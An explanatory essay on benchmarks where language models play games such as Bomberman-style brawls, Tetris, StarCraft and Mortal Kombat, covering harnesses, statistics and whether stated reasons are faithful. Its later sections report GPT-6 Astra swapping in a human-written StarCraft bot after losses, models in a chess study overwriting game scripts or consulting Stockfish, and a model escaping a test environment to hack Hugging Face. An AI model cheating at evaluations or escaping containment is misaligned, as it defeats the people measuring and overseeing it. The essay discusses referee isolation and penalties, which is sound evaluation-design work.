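TokenBrawl is a two-player game modelled on *Bomberman*, a console series in which characters walk around a maze, blow up bricks and try to catch each other in the blast. Its developer released it in April 2026 for language models to play against each other in real time. The board is 15 tiles wide and 13 high. A bomb explodes about six seconds after a player places it, and a match lasts at most three minutes. The game decides the result by going through a list of win conditions in order of priority until one settles the match. A model can move to a tile, move to a tile and bomb, bomb where it stands, or wait.

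*A Bomberman-style 1v1 game where LLMs compete in real time* (sunandsurf, 2026) lists the developer's three criteria for the game. It had to create a trade-off between speed and quality of reasoning, so that small models would make more moves and large models would make better ones. It needed a good harness, which meant describing the board in text because models are still slow and inaccurate with images. It also had to be fun to watch.

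TokenBrawl is a demonstration. sunandsurf announced it with a video but no ranking, win rates or number of matches, so nobody can say yet whether the first criterion holds. The rules do penalize slow models. Suppose the harness requests a new action as soon as the last reply arrives, and walking to safety takes one second. If the opponent places a bomb just after the model receives the board, the model has to finish one answer before it receives a board that shows the bomb, then write another to escape. It survives if 2Δt + 1 is less than 6, so its latency Δt has to be under 2.5 seconds. A model that bombs its own tile needs only one more answer to escape, so its latency has to be under five seconds. The slowest model in *Realtime-Bench* averaged more than ten seconds between actions, so it would usually blow itself up when it used "bomb here".

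### From the board to a walking character

In an invented position, with columns counted from the left and rows from the top, the model's character is at (3,5). A solid wall is at (4,5), and a brick at (7,5) stands between the character and its opponent. The harness writes this position out as structured text.

The model reads the text and decides to blow up the brick. It replies in JSON, a format of named fields that a program can read without interpreting prose. The reply gives the action (move and bomb), the target tile (6,5) and a short reason, perhaps that removing the brick will open a path to the opponent.

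The harness checks that the action exists and that the character can reach the tile. A pathfinder then works out the route. A common method marks every free tile one step from the character, then every free tile two steps away, and so on until it reaches the target, then traces the steps back. The direct route is blocked at (4,5), so the character goes up to (3,4), right through (4,4) and (5,4) to (6,4), and down to (6,5). The game engine animates the five steps and places the bomb.

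| Part of the skill | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Locating characters, walls and bombs | Harness |
| Choosing a target tile | Model |
| Deciding whether to bomb, and when | Model |
| Finding a way around the wall | Harness |
| Walking the route without a wrong turn | Harness |
| Getting away from the bomb | Model chooses where to go, harness chooses the way |

The last row depends on whether the pathfinder avoids tiles that are about to explode, which a spectator could easily miss. If it only looks for the shortest route, it may lead the character through one of those tiles. A pathfinder that avoids them does much of the dodging itself, so a model that doesn't account for blasts will still look careful.

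### The same decision one step at a time

With single-step moves like those in SnakeBench, the model would need six replies for the same plan: up, right, right, right, down, bomb. In each reply, it could make a mistake that the pathfinder had ruled out. It could walk into the wall at (4,5) because the target lies in that direction, confuse the row numbering and go down instead of up, or reverse course repeatedly partway through. If each reply were right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan would succeed 89% of the time (0.98 to the power of 6).

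Time is the bigger problem. At three seconds per reply, the plan takes 18 seconds if each step needs its own reply, instead of three seconds plus walking time. A model at that speed can take at most two steps before a bomb goes off, so it might not escape even if every step is right. High-level actions such as "move to (6,5)" make the game playable for slow models because the character keeps walking while the model generates its next reply. They also weaken the penalty for slowness that the developer wanted.

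Single steps do let a model react to a bomb that appears on its route. With a high-level action, the character may keep walking toward the bomb until the model's next reply arrives.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases in which a model chose a direction that led into a wall, although it correctly answered that the way was blocked when asked separately. The model was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and it had to move one step at a time through a nine-by-nine maze to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Three cases don't show how common this is, but they do show that a pathfinder can hide two weaknesses, misreading the board and failing to act on a correct reading. Playing the same models with and without the pathfinder, as lmgame-Bench did with its own harness for other games, would measure the combined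 effect of both weaknesses.

### What a spectator can learn from a replay

TokenBrawl shows each model's stated reasons in side panels, marks intended routes with lines on the board, and flags illegal moves with badges. When a character dies, a log lists its last five actions.

The log is good evidence of what happened. If it ends with "bomb here", "wait", "wait", the character died because it stayed next to its own bomb, which is clear without knowing the model's reasoning. If it ends with a move to a safe tile that came half a second too late, the model chose the right move but was too slow. The badges help distinguish bad tactics from bad formatting.

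The line on the board is the pathfinder's route, so it shows the destination the model chose but not how the model planned to get there. The log's five actions may also be too few to include the decision that trapped the character. If a fast model replies "wait" once a second, the log covers about five seconds, which is less than the fuse of a single bomb.

A replay also can't show that a game is typical. If a model blows itself up in the only match observed, the 95% confidence interval for how often it does so runs from 2.5% to 100%. Published clips are worse evidence than a random match because someone chose them. If a model pulls off a clever trap in one game out of ten, a developer who records 20 games has an 88% chance of capturing at least one.

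### Whether the stated reason caused the move

Viewers may draw a stronger conclusion from the side panels, that the text explains why the model moved. Some organisers say this outright. LAION's *Game Reasoning Arena*, a platform where models play board games, advertises logs of a model's "complete thought process" for each move. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) defends a similar view for game-theory matches, in which models had to write a rationale before giving a move. It calls the rationale "the pathway, not the echo", on the evidence that rationales varied with behaviour. For instance, models cooperated less when they wrote about what their opponent was like. But the same correlation would appear if a model had already chosen its move and then wrote a reason to match.

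*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which is about models that control vehicles, distinguishes faithful systems, in which the written reasoning produces the action, from those in which it only accompanies the action. To tell which kind a system is, researchers have to interfere with the reasoning and see whether the action changes.

Okcu and colleagues did this in their maze. First they interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. The probability it gave to the move it would eventually make rose from 0.35 early on to 0.92 by the last quarter of the text. In the median decision, the preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through, so the model wrote about half of its reasoning after it had in effect chosen. When the text announced a decision, the choice had nearly always settled already, typically 523 tokens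 earlier.

Then they gave the model the maze from one decision and part of the reasoning from another, where it had made a different move. It put a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 on the move from the borrowed reasoning and only 0.13 to 0.17 on the move it had originally made in that maze. Adding one sentence that declared the second-choice move correct changed the model's choice every time when its confidence in its eventual move was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when its confidence was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

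So the reasoning did influence the move, but it wasn't a reliable account of why the model's preferred move changed. In the decisions where the model also answered questions about its surroundings, its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those cases included an answer that went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. A spectator who reads "I noticed the wall, so I turned" therefore has reason to doubt that noticing the wall caused the turn.

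These were long reasoning texts, whereas an arcade display usually has room for a sentence or two. The closest test of such short explanations comes from chess. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) had models explain their moves in 200 endgame puzzles, removed every mention of the move from the explanation, and asked a second model to guess it. On a subset of 50 puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B guessed the move 5% of the time from the position alone and 7% with the edited explanation, a difference that could be chance. With the unedited explanation it guessed correctly 68% of the time, mostly because the text named the move. GPT-4.1 mini guessed the move from its own edited explanations 38 to 40% of the time, but recovered the correct solution only 6 to 9% of the time. The explanations evidently fit the move the model had chosen, whether or not it was a good one.

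The order of the fields in the JSON reply matters too. A language model writes from left to right, so if the action comes before the reason, the model has chosen its move before it writes the explanation, as *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) points out. The explanation in the side panel then can't have caused the move. The request for an explanation might still have influenced it, because that request is already in the prompt when the model chooses. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) tested three open models that had to answer first, and they did better when the prompt asked for a justification afterwards than when it asked for a summary. Reasoning models can also think at length before they begin the JSON, in which case the panel shows a short summary of reasoning that the spectator never sees.

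How much to trust a stated reason probably depends on the decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes earlier findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. A model may need it to work out whether a character can cross four tiles before a bomb explodes. It almost certainly doesn't need it to decide to approach the nearest brick, and it could attach many sensible reasons to that choice. Reading the text does little to distinguish these cases. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the concepts active inside a model when it reasons and when it answers directly, and concluded that even a close match doesn't establish faithfulness without a causal test.

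TokenBrawl could run a simple version of that test, provided the reason comes first in the reply. The developer would save a position, replace "the opponent is trapped on the right" with "the opponent is trapped on the left", and have the model complete the reply. If the model still chose the same tile, the original sentence probably didn't cause that choice.

### Two projects from autumn 2026

*jevman*, from Opper AI, a Stockholm company that sells access to AI models, has the measurements that TokenBrawl lacks. Six models each played 100 games of *Pac-Man*, the arcade game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase them. All six were decision models, which take a situation and a set of options and return one option, or a probability for each, without a written answer (Zinner, 2026, *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)*). A jevman replay therefore contains no stated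 reasons that a viewer could misread.

The action set is coarser than single steps but finer than TokenBrawl's. The model chooses a direction only at junctions, and Pac-Man follows the corridor in between. This removes many decisions that hardly test anything but still leaves the route to the model, which a pathfinder would not.

If a model takes more than two seconds to answer, a simple backup rule chooses the direction instead. Opper AI reports how often this happened for each model, which matters because a model that was always late would earn the backup rule's score. Listing the backup rule as a seventh player would show what that score is.

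Two models tie if their average scores are within each other's margin of error, which is two standard errors. This is better than ranking them by tiny differences, but it breaks ties slightly too easily. If each model plays 100 games and their scores vary equally, a lead of just over 0.2 standard deviations breaks a tie, but a lead has to reach about 0.28 standard deviations to be significant at the 95% level.

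Anyone can submit results for another model. The software replays every submitted game and checks that the recorded moves produce the claimed score. This catches invented scores, but it can't detect whether a person or a search program chose the moves, or whether someone ran 1,000 games and sent in the best 100. Opper AI sensibly labels these entries as self-reported.

Each model in jevman plays alone against the same scripted ghosts. That makes it easy to compare a new model with one tested months earlier, but it also means jevman isn't a head-to-head benchmark.

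Tiny AI Arena is instead a turn-based battle among four players. Taking turns removes the trade-off between speed and quality that TokenBrawl was built around. A win is harder to interpret with four players, because a player with no advantage would win a quarter of the time, and a weak player can win more often than that by staying out of the way while the strong ones fight each other. Replays are especially useful here because they show whether the winner eliminated its rivals or merely outlasted them.

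## Models that write a program to play: Tetris and StarCraft

In *Tetris*, shapes made of four squares fall one at a time, and the player turns and shifts each one before it lands. A full row disappears and scores points, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. Yoko Li, who works at the venture capital firm a16z, wanted to play it against a language model. *I Built TetrisBench, Where LLMs Compete at Playing Tetris* (Li, 2026) describes Li's first harness, which was much like SnakeBench's. For every piece, the harness gave the model the board, the piece and the legal placements as structured text, and the model replied with a move.

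Li tried five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and they played terribly. Their moves were inconsistent and often self-destructive, and Gemini 3 Flash had trouble clearing any rows. The models also took so long to reason about each piece that the game stopped being fun.

Li then asked for a program instead of a move. The model writes a function that scores any placement, and the harness runs it on every legal placement and plays the one that scores best. The model decides when to rewrite the function as the board changes. The models beat most people when playing this way.

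### How a scoring function chooses

Programmers used this method long before language models could. *Emacs Autotetris Mode* (2014) describes a program that simulates placing each new piece in every position and orientation, adds up five measurements of each resulting board, and picks the placement with the best total. It kept playing until the pieces fell too fast for it to move them into place.

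A simple scoring function might use four measurements:

score = 4 × rows cleared − 12 × holes − height − bumpiness

A hole is an empty square with a filled square somewhere above it. Height is the sum of the heights of all the columns, and bumpiness is the sum of the differences in height between neighbouring columns. The weights here are invented. Suppose a two-by-two piece (O) arrives on a board six columns wide:

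```
Before      Left        Right
..##..      OO##..      ..##..
..##..      OO##..      ..##OO
####..      ####..      ####OO
####.#      ####.#      ####.#
```

On the right, the piece completes the second row from the bottom. That row disappears and everything above it drops one row, which leaves an empty square buried in the bottom row. The other three positions are clearly worse.

| Placement | Rows cleared | Holes | Height | Bumpiness | Score |
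|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0 | 17 | 5 | −22 |
| Right | 1 | 1 | 12 | 3 | −23 |

The program chooses the placement on the left because it scores one point higher. This leaves a gap where a T-shaped piece on its side would later clear two rows at once. If a cleared row were worth 6 points instead of 4, the placement on the right would score −21 and the program would choose it, clearing a row immediately. A model that revises its function during a game changes point values like this one or adds new measurements.

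Li saw two styles of play among the models. Some wrote functions that prioritized clearing rows early, even if the piles grew tall, while others wrote functions that kept the board flat to survive longer, even if they scored fewer points. The prompt specified neither style.

### Win rates and untidy boards

The models played each other with the same sequence of pieces. Gemini 3 Pro won 62.0% of its games and rewrote its function 1.22 times per game on average, the least of any model. Gemini 3 Flash won 60.3% and rewrote its function the most, 2.68 times per game. Li's statistics cover a little over 800 games in total. Even if each model had played 800 games, a difference in win rates of less than nearly five points could be due to chance, so these two results don't show whether frequent or rare revision works better. Some other models kept switching strategies, and some kept a function that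 no longer suited the board.

The best human players still beat some of the models. TAFOKINTS, who used to play *Tetris* competitively, beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 22,300 points to 15,700 after Opus had played 21 perfect rounds. TAFOKINTS's board was untidy, with a bumpiness of 12 to 19, but never had more than one hole. Li's explanation is that models play well on the clean boards their functions were written for but struggle on unusual ones.

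That may be right, but a simpler possible explanation is that Opus's weights were wrong for the scoring system. In most versions of *Tetris*, clearing four rows at once earns far more than clearing them one by one, and to prepare for it a player leaves a deep gap at one side. This makes the board bumpy without creating holes, like the left placement above. A function with a large penalty for bumpiness will avoid such boards even when they are worth the most. If so, Opus would have lost on an ordinary board too. Adding a fixed scorer like the one from 2014 as an opponent would show how much the models' own revisions add.

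### What changes when a program plays

*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison between choosing moves and writing a program to play. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash in three roles on 16 one-player text games, where the maximum reward is 1.

| Who chooses the moves | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its own code rejecting illegal moves | 0.745 |
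| A program written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort | 0.844 |

The program beat the model that wrote it and, on average, the much stronger GPT-5.2 at high effort. But Gemini revised the program up to 256 times per game using feedback on its results, while GPT-5.2 had no practice. GPT-5.2 also did better in five of the games and worse in only three, so the program's higher average comes from large leads in a few games. Lou and colleagues didn't try this with two-player games, where a program usually has to search through an opponent's possible replies.

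Once written, the program plays with almost no latency, which is also how GPT-6 Astra's scripts avoided the real-time constraint in Gym-Anything-RT. Games also become fast and very cheap to run. If a game takes 200 moves, a model that needs three seconds per move takes about a week to play 1,000 games one after another, while a program that needs a millisecond per move takes a little over three minutes. Lou and colleagues spent about $640 on their GPT-5.2 matches and almost nothing on the program's matches.

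Thousands of games can settle which of two programs is better, but they are much weaker evidence of which model is the better programmer. If each model writes one program, the sample is one program per model, however many games are played. Comparing the models requires each to write several programs from scratch, which is still slow and expensive.

### Five rounds of revision: LLM Skirmish

In the contest LLM Skirmish (February 2026), five models wrote JavaScript programs to play a strategy game. Each player starts with one fighter, three workers and a base that produces units, and wins by destroying the other base within 2,000 frames. If both bases survive, the score decides the winner. In each round, every model submitted a script and played the other four once. It could then read the results and revise its script for the next round. Over five tournaments of five rounds, each model wrote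 25 scripts and played 100 matches.

| Model | Wins–losses | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85–15 | 1778 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68–32 | 1625 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 39–61 | 1427 |
| GLM 4.7 | 32–68 | 1372 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26–74 | 1297 |

To see whether revision helped, the organisers then had all 125 scripts play each other once, for a total of 7,750 matches. Scripts from every round faced the same opponents, whereas in the tournament a model could win more in round 5 just because its rivals had got worse. Between round 1 and round 5, the average win rate rose by 20 percentage points for Opus, 16 for GLM, 7 for GPT-5.2 and 6 for Grok.

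Gemini 3 Pro's first scripts were the best of any model's, winning 70% of their matches, but its scripts from rounds 2 to 5 won only 15%. The first scripts were about a quarter as long as those of Opus and GPT-5.2, and sent cheap fighters straight at the enemy base. Before revising, Gemini loaded more of the previous round's results into its input than any other model. LLM Skirmish suggests "context rot", a decline in quality as the input grows longer, as the likely cause, but adds that the coding harness may have suited Gemini badly.

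Gemini would have done much better by keeping its first scripts. Four fifths of the 125 scripts come from later rounds, so Gemini's first scripts were already beating revised opponents. Twenty of those opponents were Gemini's own bad revisions, but even if a first script beat all of them, it still won about 64% of its other matches. A harness that let a model test its new script against its old one would probably have prevented most of the decline.

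The contest also reports that GPT-5.2 gets nearly 1.7 times as much Elo per dollar as Opus, which cost $4.12 per round. This ratio means very little because Elo ratings have no fixed zero. Subtracting 1,500 points from every rating would put Opus ahead on this measure.

### What models do between rounds: CodeClash

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) studied revision on a much larger scale. Eight models played one-on-one tournaments in six games, including poker, tank battles and BattleSnake, a version of Snake for programs. Each tournament has 15 rounds. In each round, both models get up to 30 turns to edit their code, and then their programs play 1,000 games against each other. The program that wins more games wins the round. The harness copies the game logs into each model's files. A model remembers nothing else from earlier rounds, so it has to write down anything it will need later.

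Across 1,680 tournaments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall rating (1389), followed by GPT-5 (1360) and o3 (1343). The order varied by game. Sonnet came fourth in poker and first in BattleSnake, where the much smaller GPT-5 mini came second.

The models were poor at finding out why they had lost. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to label what each model did between rounds, and its labels agreed with those of human reviewers 88 to 94% of the time. In more than 65% of rounds, every model except the two Claude models made edits that had no basis in anything it had read or run. In BattleSnake, Sonnet 4.5 gave an unsupported reason for a defeat in 46% of rounds, often after reading only the first lines of one log. It tested its changes in 56% of rounds, more than any other model, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 20%.

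These habits sound fatal, but o3 still came third. Either testing mattered less than it seems or o3 wrote good enough code without it.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that models adapt badly after a defeat. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. However, a model's win rate could drop this much after a loss without any failure to adapt. Suppose a model wins 95% of rounds against weak opponents and 20% against strong ones, and 68% of its rounds are against weak opponents, so it wins 71% overall. Most of its losses are to strong opponents, which it faces again in the next round, so it wins only 29% of rounds after a loss. To show that models adapt badly, the researchers would have to compare rounds against the same opponent.

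Models also tried to work their way up a ladder of 58 human-written programs in one game and a ladder of 264 in another. No model finished either ladder.

### Repairing a weak program and improving a good one

How much revision helps depends heavily on the starting program. In *OptiArena*, Peng and Wang (2026) gave 12 models five attempts to improve a program for each of five games, including Othello, Connect Four and the number puzzle 2048. When the program was deliberately weak, the models replaced it in 54 of 60 cases. When it was competent, the harness kept the original in 47 of 60 cases. Of the other 13 final programs, eight were better than the original and five were worse.

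Many of the gains and losses reported for the competent programs are noise. Scores changed in 33 of the 60 cases but the code changed in only 13, so at least 20 of the score changes occurred with identical code. The typical result was about the same after 10 or 15 edits as after five.

A program can win more often without playing better. Connect Four is solved, so Peng and Wang could check each move against perfect play. The programs written by five models won more often than the weak original program, but for three of the five, the share of perfect moves stayed the same or fell. Those three probably exploited weaknesses in the opponent used for scoring.

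### One hour to write a StarCraft bot

*StarCraft* is much more complex than a simple arcade game. Players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. It is useful here for its method, because people have spent years writing programs, or bots, to play it, and those bots can serve as baseline opponents. McPheeters (2026) published the first version of *StarSkirmish Bench* in September. Each model gets one hour to write a C++ bot, starting from a skeleton that only mines. The model can compile its code, play practice games against bots of different strengths, and read what happened.

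Ten models each wrote five bots. These 50 bots played each other and 12 reference bots, of which nine were competitive human-written bots and three were simple demonstration bots. To score a model, McPheeters used its average Elo rating to predict how often it would beat each reference bot, averaged these predictions, and rescaled the result so that the weakest demonstration bot scores 0 and Stardust, the best human-written bot, scores 100. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were effectively tied for first.

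*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) replaced this scale in October with a plain win rate against 13 fixed opponents, ten of them competitive. The models' bots no longer play each other, so version 0.2 isn't strictly a head-to-head benchmark, but new models can be added without replaying old games. GPT-6 Astra came first, clearly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with scores between 37 and 39, too close to rank them, since Argon's best and worst bots were 18 points apart.

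Those scores are less impressive than they look, because three of the 13 opponents are demonstration bots that are easy to beat. A bot that beat those three every time and lost every other game would score 23. If a model with a score of 38 won all its games against them, it won only 19% of its games against the ten competitive bots. Against the three best, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, even GPT-6 Astra won only 7%, or about 19 of 270 games. Those three bots took far more than an hour to build, so the result doesn't show what a model could do with a week.

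The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. Astra, Sol and Argon started playing those bots early, while their own bots were still losing. Muse Wonder Full, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna rarely or never played them. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception. It scored 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

Hard practice probably makes better bots, but nine models are too few to prove it. A stronger programmer may also get a working bot sooner and have more of the hour left for practice. Latency still matters in StarSkirmish because a model that writes faster gets more done within the hour.

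Models also practise against the same 13 bots that determine their score, which is a flaw in the design. The seven strongest make up more than half of the exam, so a model may learn to beat those seven rather than to play better, as some of the Connect Four programs seem to have done. Reserving two or three bots for scoring would show how much of the gain carries over to unfamiliar opponents.

In Yare.io, a one-on-one coding game, models got no practice because they could not step through or simulate a game. A commenter in *Show HN* objected that this put them at a disadvantage to people who can watch matches, and the game's creator confirmed the limitation.

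### Is it still a test of playing?

Li argues that writing a program to play the game suits language models because they learned from enormous amounts of code, whereas nobody trained them to follow a changing board for hundreds of moves. A sensible person who needed a computer to play *Tetris* well would also write a program, and it seems odd to forbid a model from doing so and then criticise it for playing badly. A match also tests things that ordinary coding tests often don't, such as whether the code runs fast enough and can handle an opponent nobody planned for. *ProxyWar* (Peng, Wang and Wu, 2026) had models write game-playing programs for tournaments and found that the results often disagreed with scores on standard coding benchmarks.

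The objection is that the model no longer makes the decisions. In TetrisBench, it may look at the board once or twice in a game, and in StarSkirmish it finishes its work before the match begins. A model can do well without being able to track where anything is. It may also do well by remembering a standard method. In OptiArena, 24 of the 60 final programs that replaced or kept a weak one contained a well-known algorithm. Peng and Wang disguised the games by changing their names and terms, which made no clear difference overall. That rules out simple reliance on the name "Othello", but a model that understands the rules can still recognise which textbook method to use.

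The objection is right about what the scores mean. Gemini 3 Flash could hardly clear a row when it had to place each piece, yet it was among the best models in TetrisBench when it wrote the scoring function. Neither result would have predicted the other. Ranking models by the programs they write is useful for choosing a coding agent, but poor evidence of how a model will behave when it has to respond to each new situation itself, as in a negotiation. Lou and colleagues left nine games out of their study because the moves are free-form text or conversation, which is hard to reduce to a short program.

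## Mortal Kombat II and StarCraft: short matches and broken rules

In early December 2026, the financial blog ZeroHedge reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had beaten GPT-6.2 Astra six games to none at the fighting game *Mortal Kombat II*. The report was based on a video by Bears Gaming Den.

By that account, the game froze every 12 frames, both sides received the same screenshot and positions, and each had up to 20 seconds to answer. At 60 frames a second, 12 frames last a fifth of a second, so a minute of fighting contains 300 decisions and could take up to 100 minutes to play. Freezing the game removes nearly all the advantage that fast models had in the 2024 *Street Fighter* contests.

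Each model's player program was prepared in its own folder, and the sides swapped characters between sets so that neither always had the better fighter. During practice, the opposing side's referee flagged a line of code, and the contest restarted. Both models ran at low reasoning effort, so the result is little evidence of how they would compare at higher effort. The time limit probably didn't rule out higher effort, since the earlier GPT-6 Astra took about 17 seconds per answer at high effort in *League of Legends*.

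### What six straight wins prove

If the two sides were equally good and the games were independent, Opus would win all six only once in 64 attempts. The 95% interval for its true win rate starts at the value of p for which six straight wins would have a 2.5% chance:

p^6 = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/6) = 0.54

The interval runs from 54% to 100%. In Elo terms, Opus's lead could be as small as 28 points or too large to measure. Opus would have needed 13 straight wins to raise the bottom of the interval to 75%.

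Even this assumes that games between the same two fixed programs are independent, which they aren't. If neither program uses random numbers and every game starts from the same saved state, all games with the same characters are identical. Swapping the characters gives a second game, and any further games repeat those two. The comparison between the models is weaker still, because each model would write a different program if it started over.

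| What the six wins amount to | Independent results | Interval starts at |
|---|---|---|
| Six independent games | 6 | 54% |
| Two different games, each repeated | 2 | 16% |
| One pair of programs | 1 | 2.5% |

The truth about the two programs is probably between the first two rows, since small differences in timing can make games diverge. The last row is closer to the truth about the models, because programs by the same model vary in quality. In the StarCraft benchmark StarSkirmish, McPheeters found that GPT-6 Astra's best and worst bots were 9 points apart on a 100-point scale, and Opus 5.5's were 8 apart.

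A referee's ruling can also change the conclusion drawn from such a short match. If Opus had forfeited one game over a disputed line of code, the score would have been 5–1 and the interval would have started at 36%, too low to rule out that Astra was the better player.

### A borrowed StarCraft bot

On October 2, 2026, viewers of a live contest on StarSkirmish saw GPT-6 Astra replace its own *StarCraft* bot with one written by a person. Astra was competing against Claude Opus 5.5 and Pluto, a human-written bot, and observers thought Astra was doing badly. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that Astra downloaded Stardust, one of the best *StarCraft* bots, which Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen created in 2020.

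Spider's Web's *Model OpenAI dostał lanie w grze. Potem zrobił coś bardzo ludzkiego* (2026) reports that McPheeters, who runs the site, quickly noticed the borrowed bot. The live audience may have helped. The benchmark on the same site had just collected 50 bots automatically, and to find a borrowed one there, someone would have had to inspect its code or the record of how the model made it.

The headline's claim that Astra got frustrated comes from a spectator's post. The reports establish that Astra lost games, then downloaded Stardust and ran it, but they don't establish why. The model's written reasoning might help, but it wouldn't settle the question, as the maze and chess experiments on stated reasons showed.

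The written rules didn't help much either. McPheeters's description of the benchmark, published six days earlier, says that each model "writes a Protoss bot in C++" (Protoss is one of the game's three factions), but it doesn't forbid downloading code. *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) says more firmly that the task was to build a bot, not import one. That is the natural reading of the objective, but an organiser who wants to penalise a breach needs to put the rule in writing.

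This rule is also harder to write than it sounds, because the October version of the benchmark gives every model the source code of three demonstration bots and two standard libraries, one that simulates combat and one that analyses maps. A ban on other people's code would disqualify nearly every entry, so the rule has to list what a model may reuse.

The substitution would have made the result meaningless as a measure of Astra's programming. In the October version, Astra's own bots won only 7% of their games against the three best human-written bots, while a copy of Stardust would win about half its games against the original.

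### Rolling back the code

McPheeters threw out the result, restored Astra's earlier code "so its not contaminated" and let it continue. A few hours later he said that it could beat top-tier bots, and Europa Press' *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026) reported that only Pluto was left to beat. The live contest gave Astra much more time than the benchmark's one hour, so this doesn't contradict the 7%.

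Those later wins are still hard to interpret. Restoring the files removes Stardust from the bot's folder, but the model's conversation or notes may still contain what it read in Stardust's code. McPheeters's post mentions restoring the code but not the conversation or notes. If the conversation continued, Astra could have reimplemented Stardust's best ideas in its own code. A new session with the restored files and no notes from after the download would have avoided this problem.

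Version 0.2 of the benchmark, published on October 15, turned off the models' web search and all other internet access. McPheeters doesn't connect this change with the incident. Another possible reason is that the new version runs each model in its own company's coding tool, and those tools have built-in web search.

### What a referee has to control

In a chess study from early 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, had models play against Stockfish and gave them command-line access to enter their moves. According to Fortune (2025), some models used this access to cheat, either by using Stockfish to choose their own moves or by overwriting the game's scripts.

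A neutral referee program prevents the second method. It keeps the position on a separate machine, accepts only moves from the players, and checks each move against the rules. Players therefore can't edit the game's files to give themselves a winning position. The referee program should also decide who won, since a player could falsify a result that comes from its own computer.

To prevent the first method, the organiser has to isolate the entries. Separate folders, as in the *Mortal Kombat II* match, help, but a program can usually read other folders on the same computer unless the operating system blocks it. It is safer to give each entry its own virtual machine, with no network connection and no copy of a strong player. The isolation has to withstand a capable model that tries to escape. Kicevski recalls that in July 2026 an OpenAI model in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped its test environment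 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while searching for a solution.

Even with isolation, the organiser still needs to inspect the code, because a model may remember parts of a public bot from its training data. An identical copy is easy to detect by comparing hashes, short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. Changing one variable name changes the hash completely, so the organiser also needs to look for long matching sequences of instructions, after removing the libraries that everyone may use. A person should review any close match, because two programmers who solve the same problem can write similar code.

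The program that plays must also be the one that was inspected. The referee can record the hash of each approved version, check it before every game, and refuse to start if it doesn't match, which would block a substitution like Astra's.

A referee from the opposing side, like the one that flagged the line in *Mortal Kombat II*, has a good reason to inspect the code closely, but it also has a reason to object to harmless code, and it may pass on what it learns about the opponent's strategy. A neutral program that runs the same checks on both entries avoids both problems. It will miss violations that nobody anticipated, so a person still has to rule on those.

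### Choosing the penalty in advance

Suppose a player would win 50 of 100 games honestly, but breaks the rules in 20 of the 50 games it is about to lose. Its win rate then depends on the organiser's policy for those 20 games.

| What happens to the 20 games | Wins–losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices, and the violations succeed | 70–30 | 70% |
| The organiser leaves them out | 50–30 | 62.5% |
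| The organiser replays them fairly | 60–40 | 60% |
| The player forfeits them | 50–50 | 50% |

Leaving out the tainted games raises the player's win rate because those games were all going to be losses. Replaying them fairly also raises it, since the player gets a second chance in games it had nearly lost. Only scoring them as forfeits brings the rate back to 50%. This bias depends on violations happening mostly in losing positions. Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing* describes that pattern in its headline, and observers in the StarCraft contest also said the download followed a run of defeats.

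The rollback in StarCraft worked like a replay, so Astra lost only some time by breaking the rules. That is defensible when the rule wasn't written down, and a harsher penalty announced afterwards would have been unfair to the entry. The restart in *Mortal Kombat II* is easier to defend because it came during practice and neither side had a lead. Once a rule is written down, a forfeit is the better default penalty for breaking it.

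Counting forfeits as losses combines playing skill and rule-following in one number. A model with a 50% win rate might obey every rule and win half its games, or forfeit half and win the rest. The organiser should publish the number of forfeits next to the record, with the code that led to each one, so that readers can judge whether the referee was right.

### When a violation is the finding

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) describes a debate over whether Astra was cheating or solving a problem in an unexpected way. The answer doesn't matter for a ranking, because a score earned by Stardust isn't evidence of Astra's skill either way. It does matter for judging Astra's conduct, because ignoring an explicit ban would be much stronger evidence of a willingness to break rules than using a method that nobody had mentioned.

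The chess study measured the models' conduct. Over hundreds of games, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat 37% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 10% of the time, according to Popular Science. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers nudged them with additional prompts. These are rates of attempts, not of games won by cheating, and the models are now about two years old.

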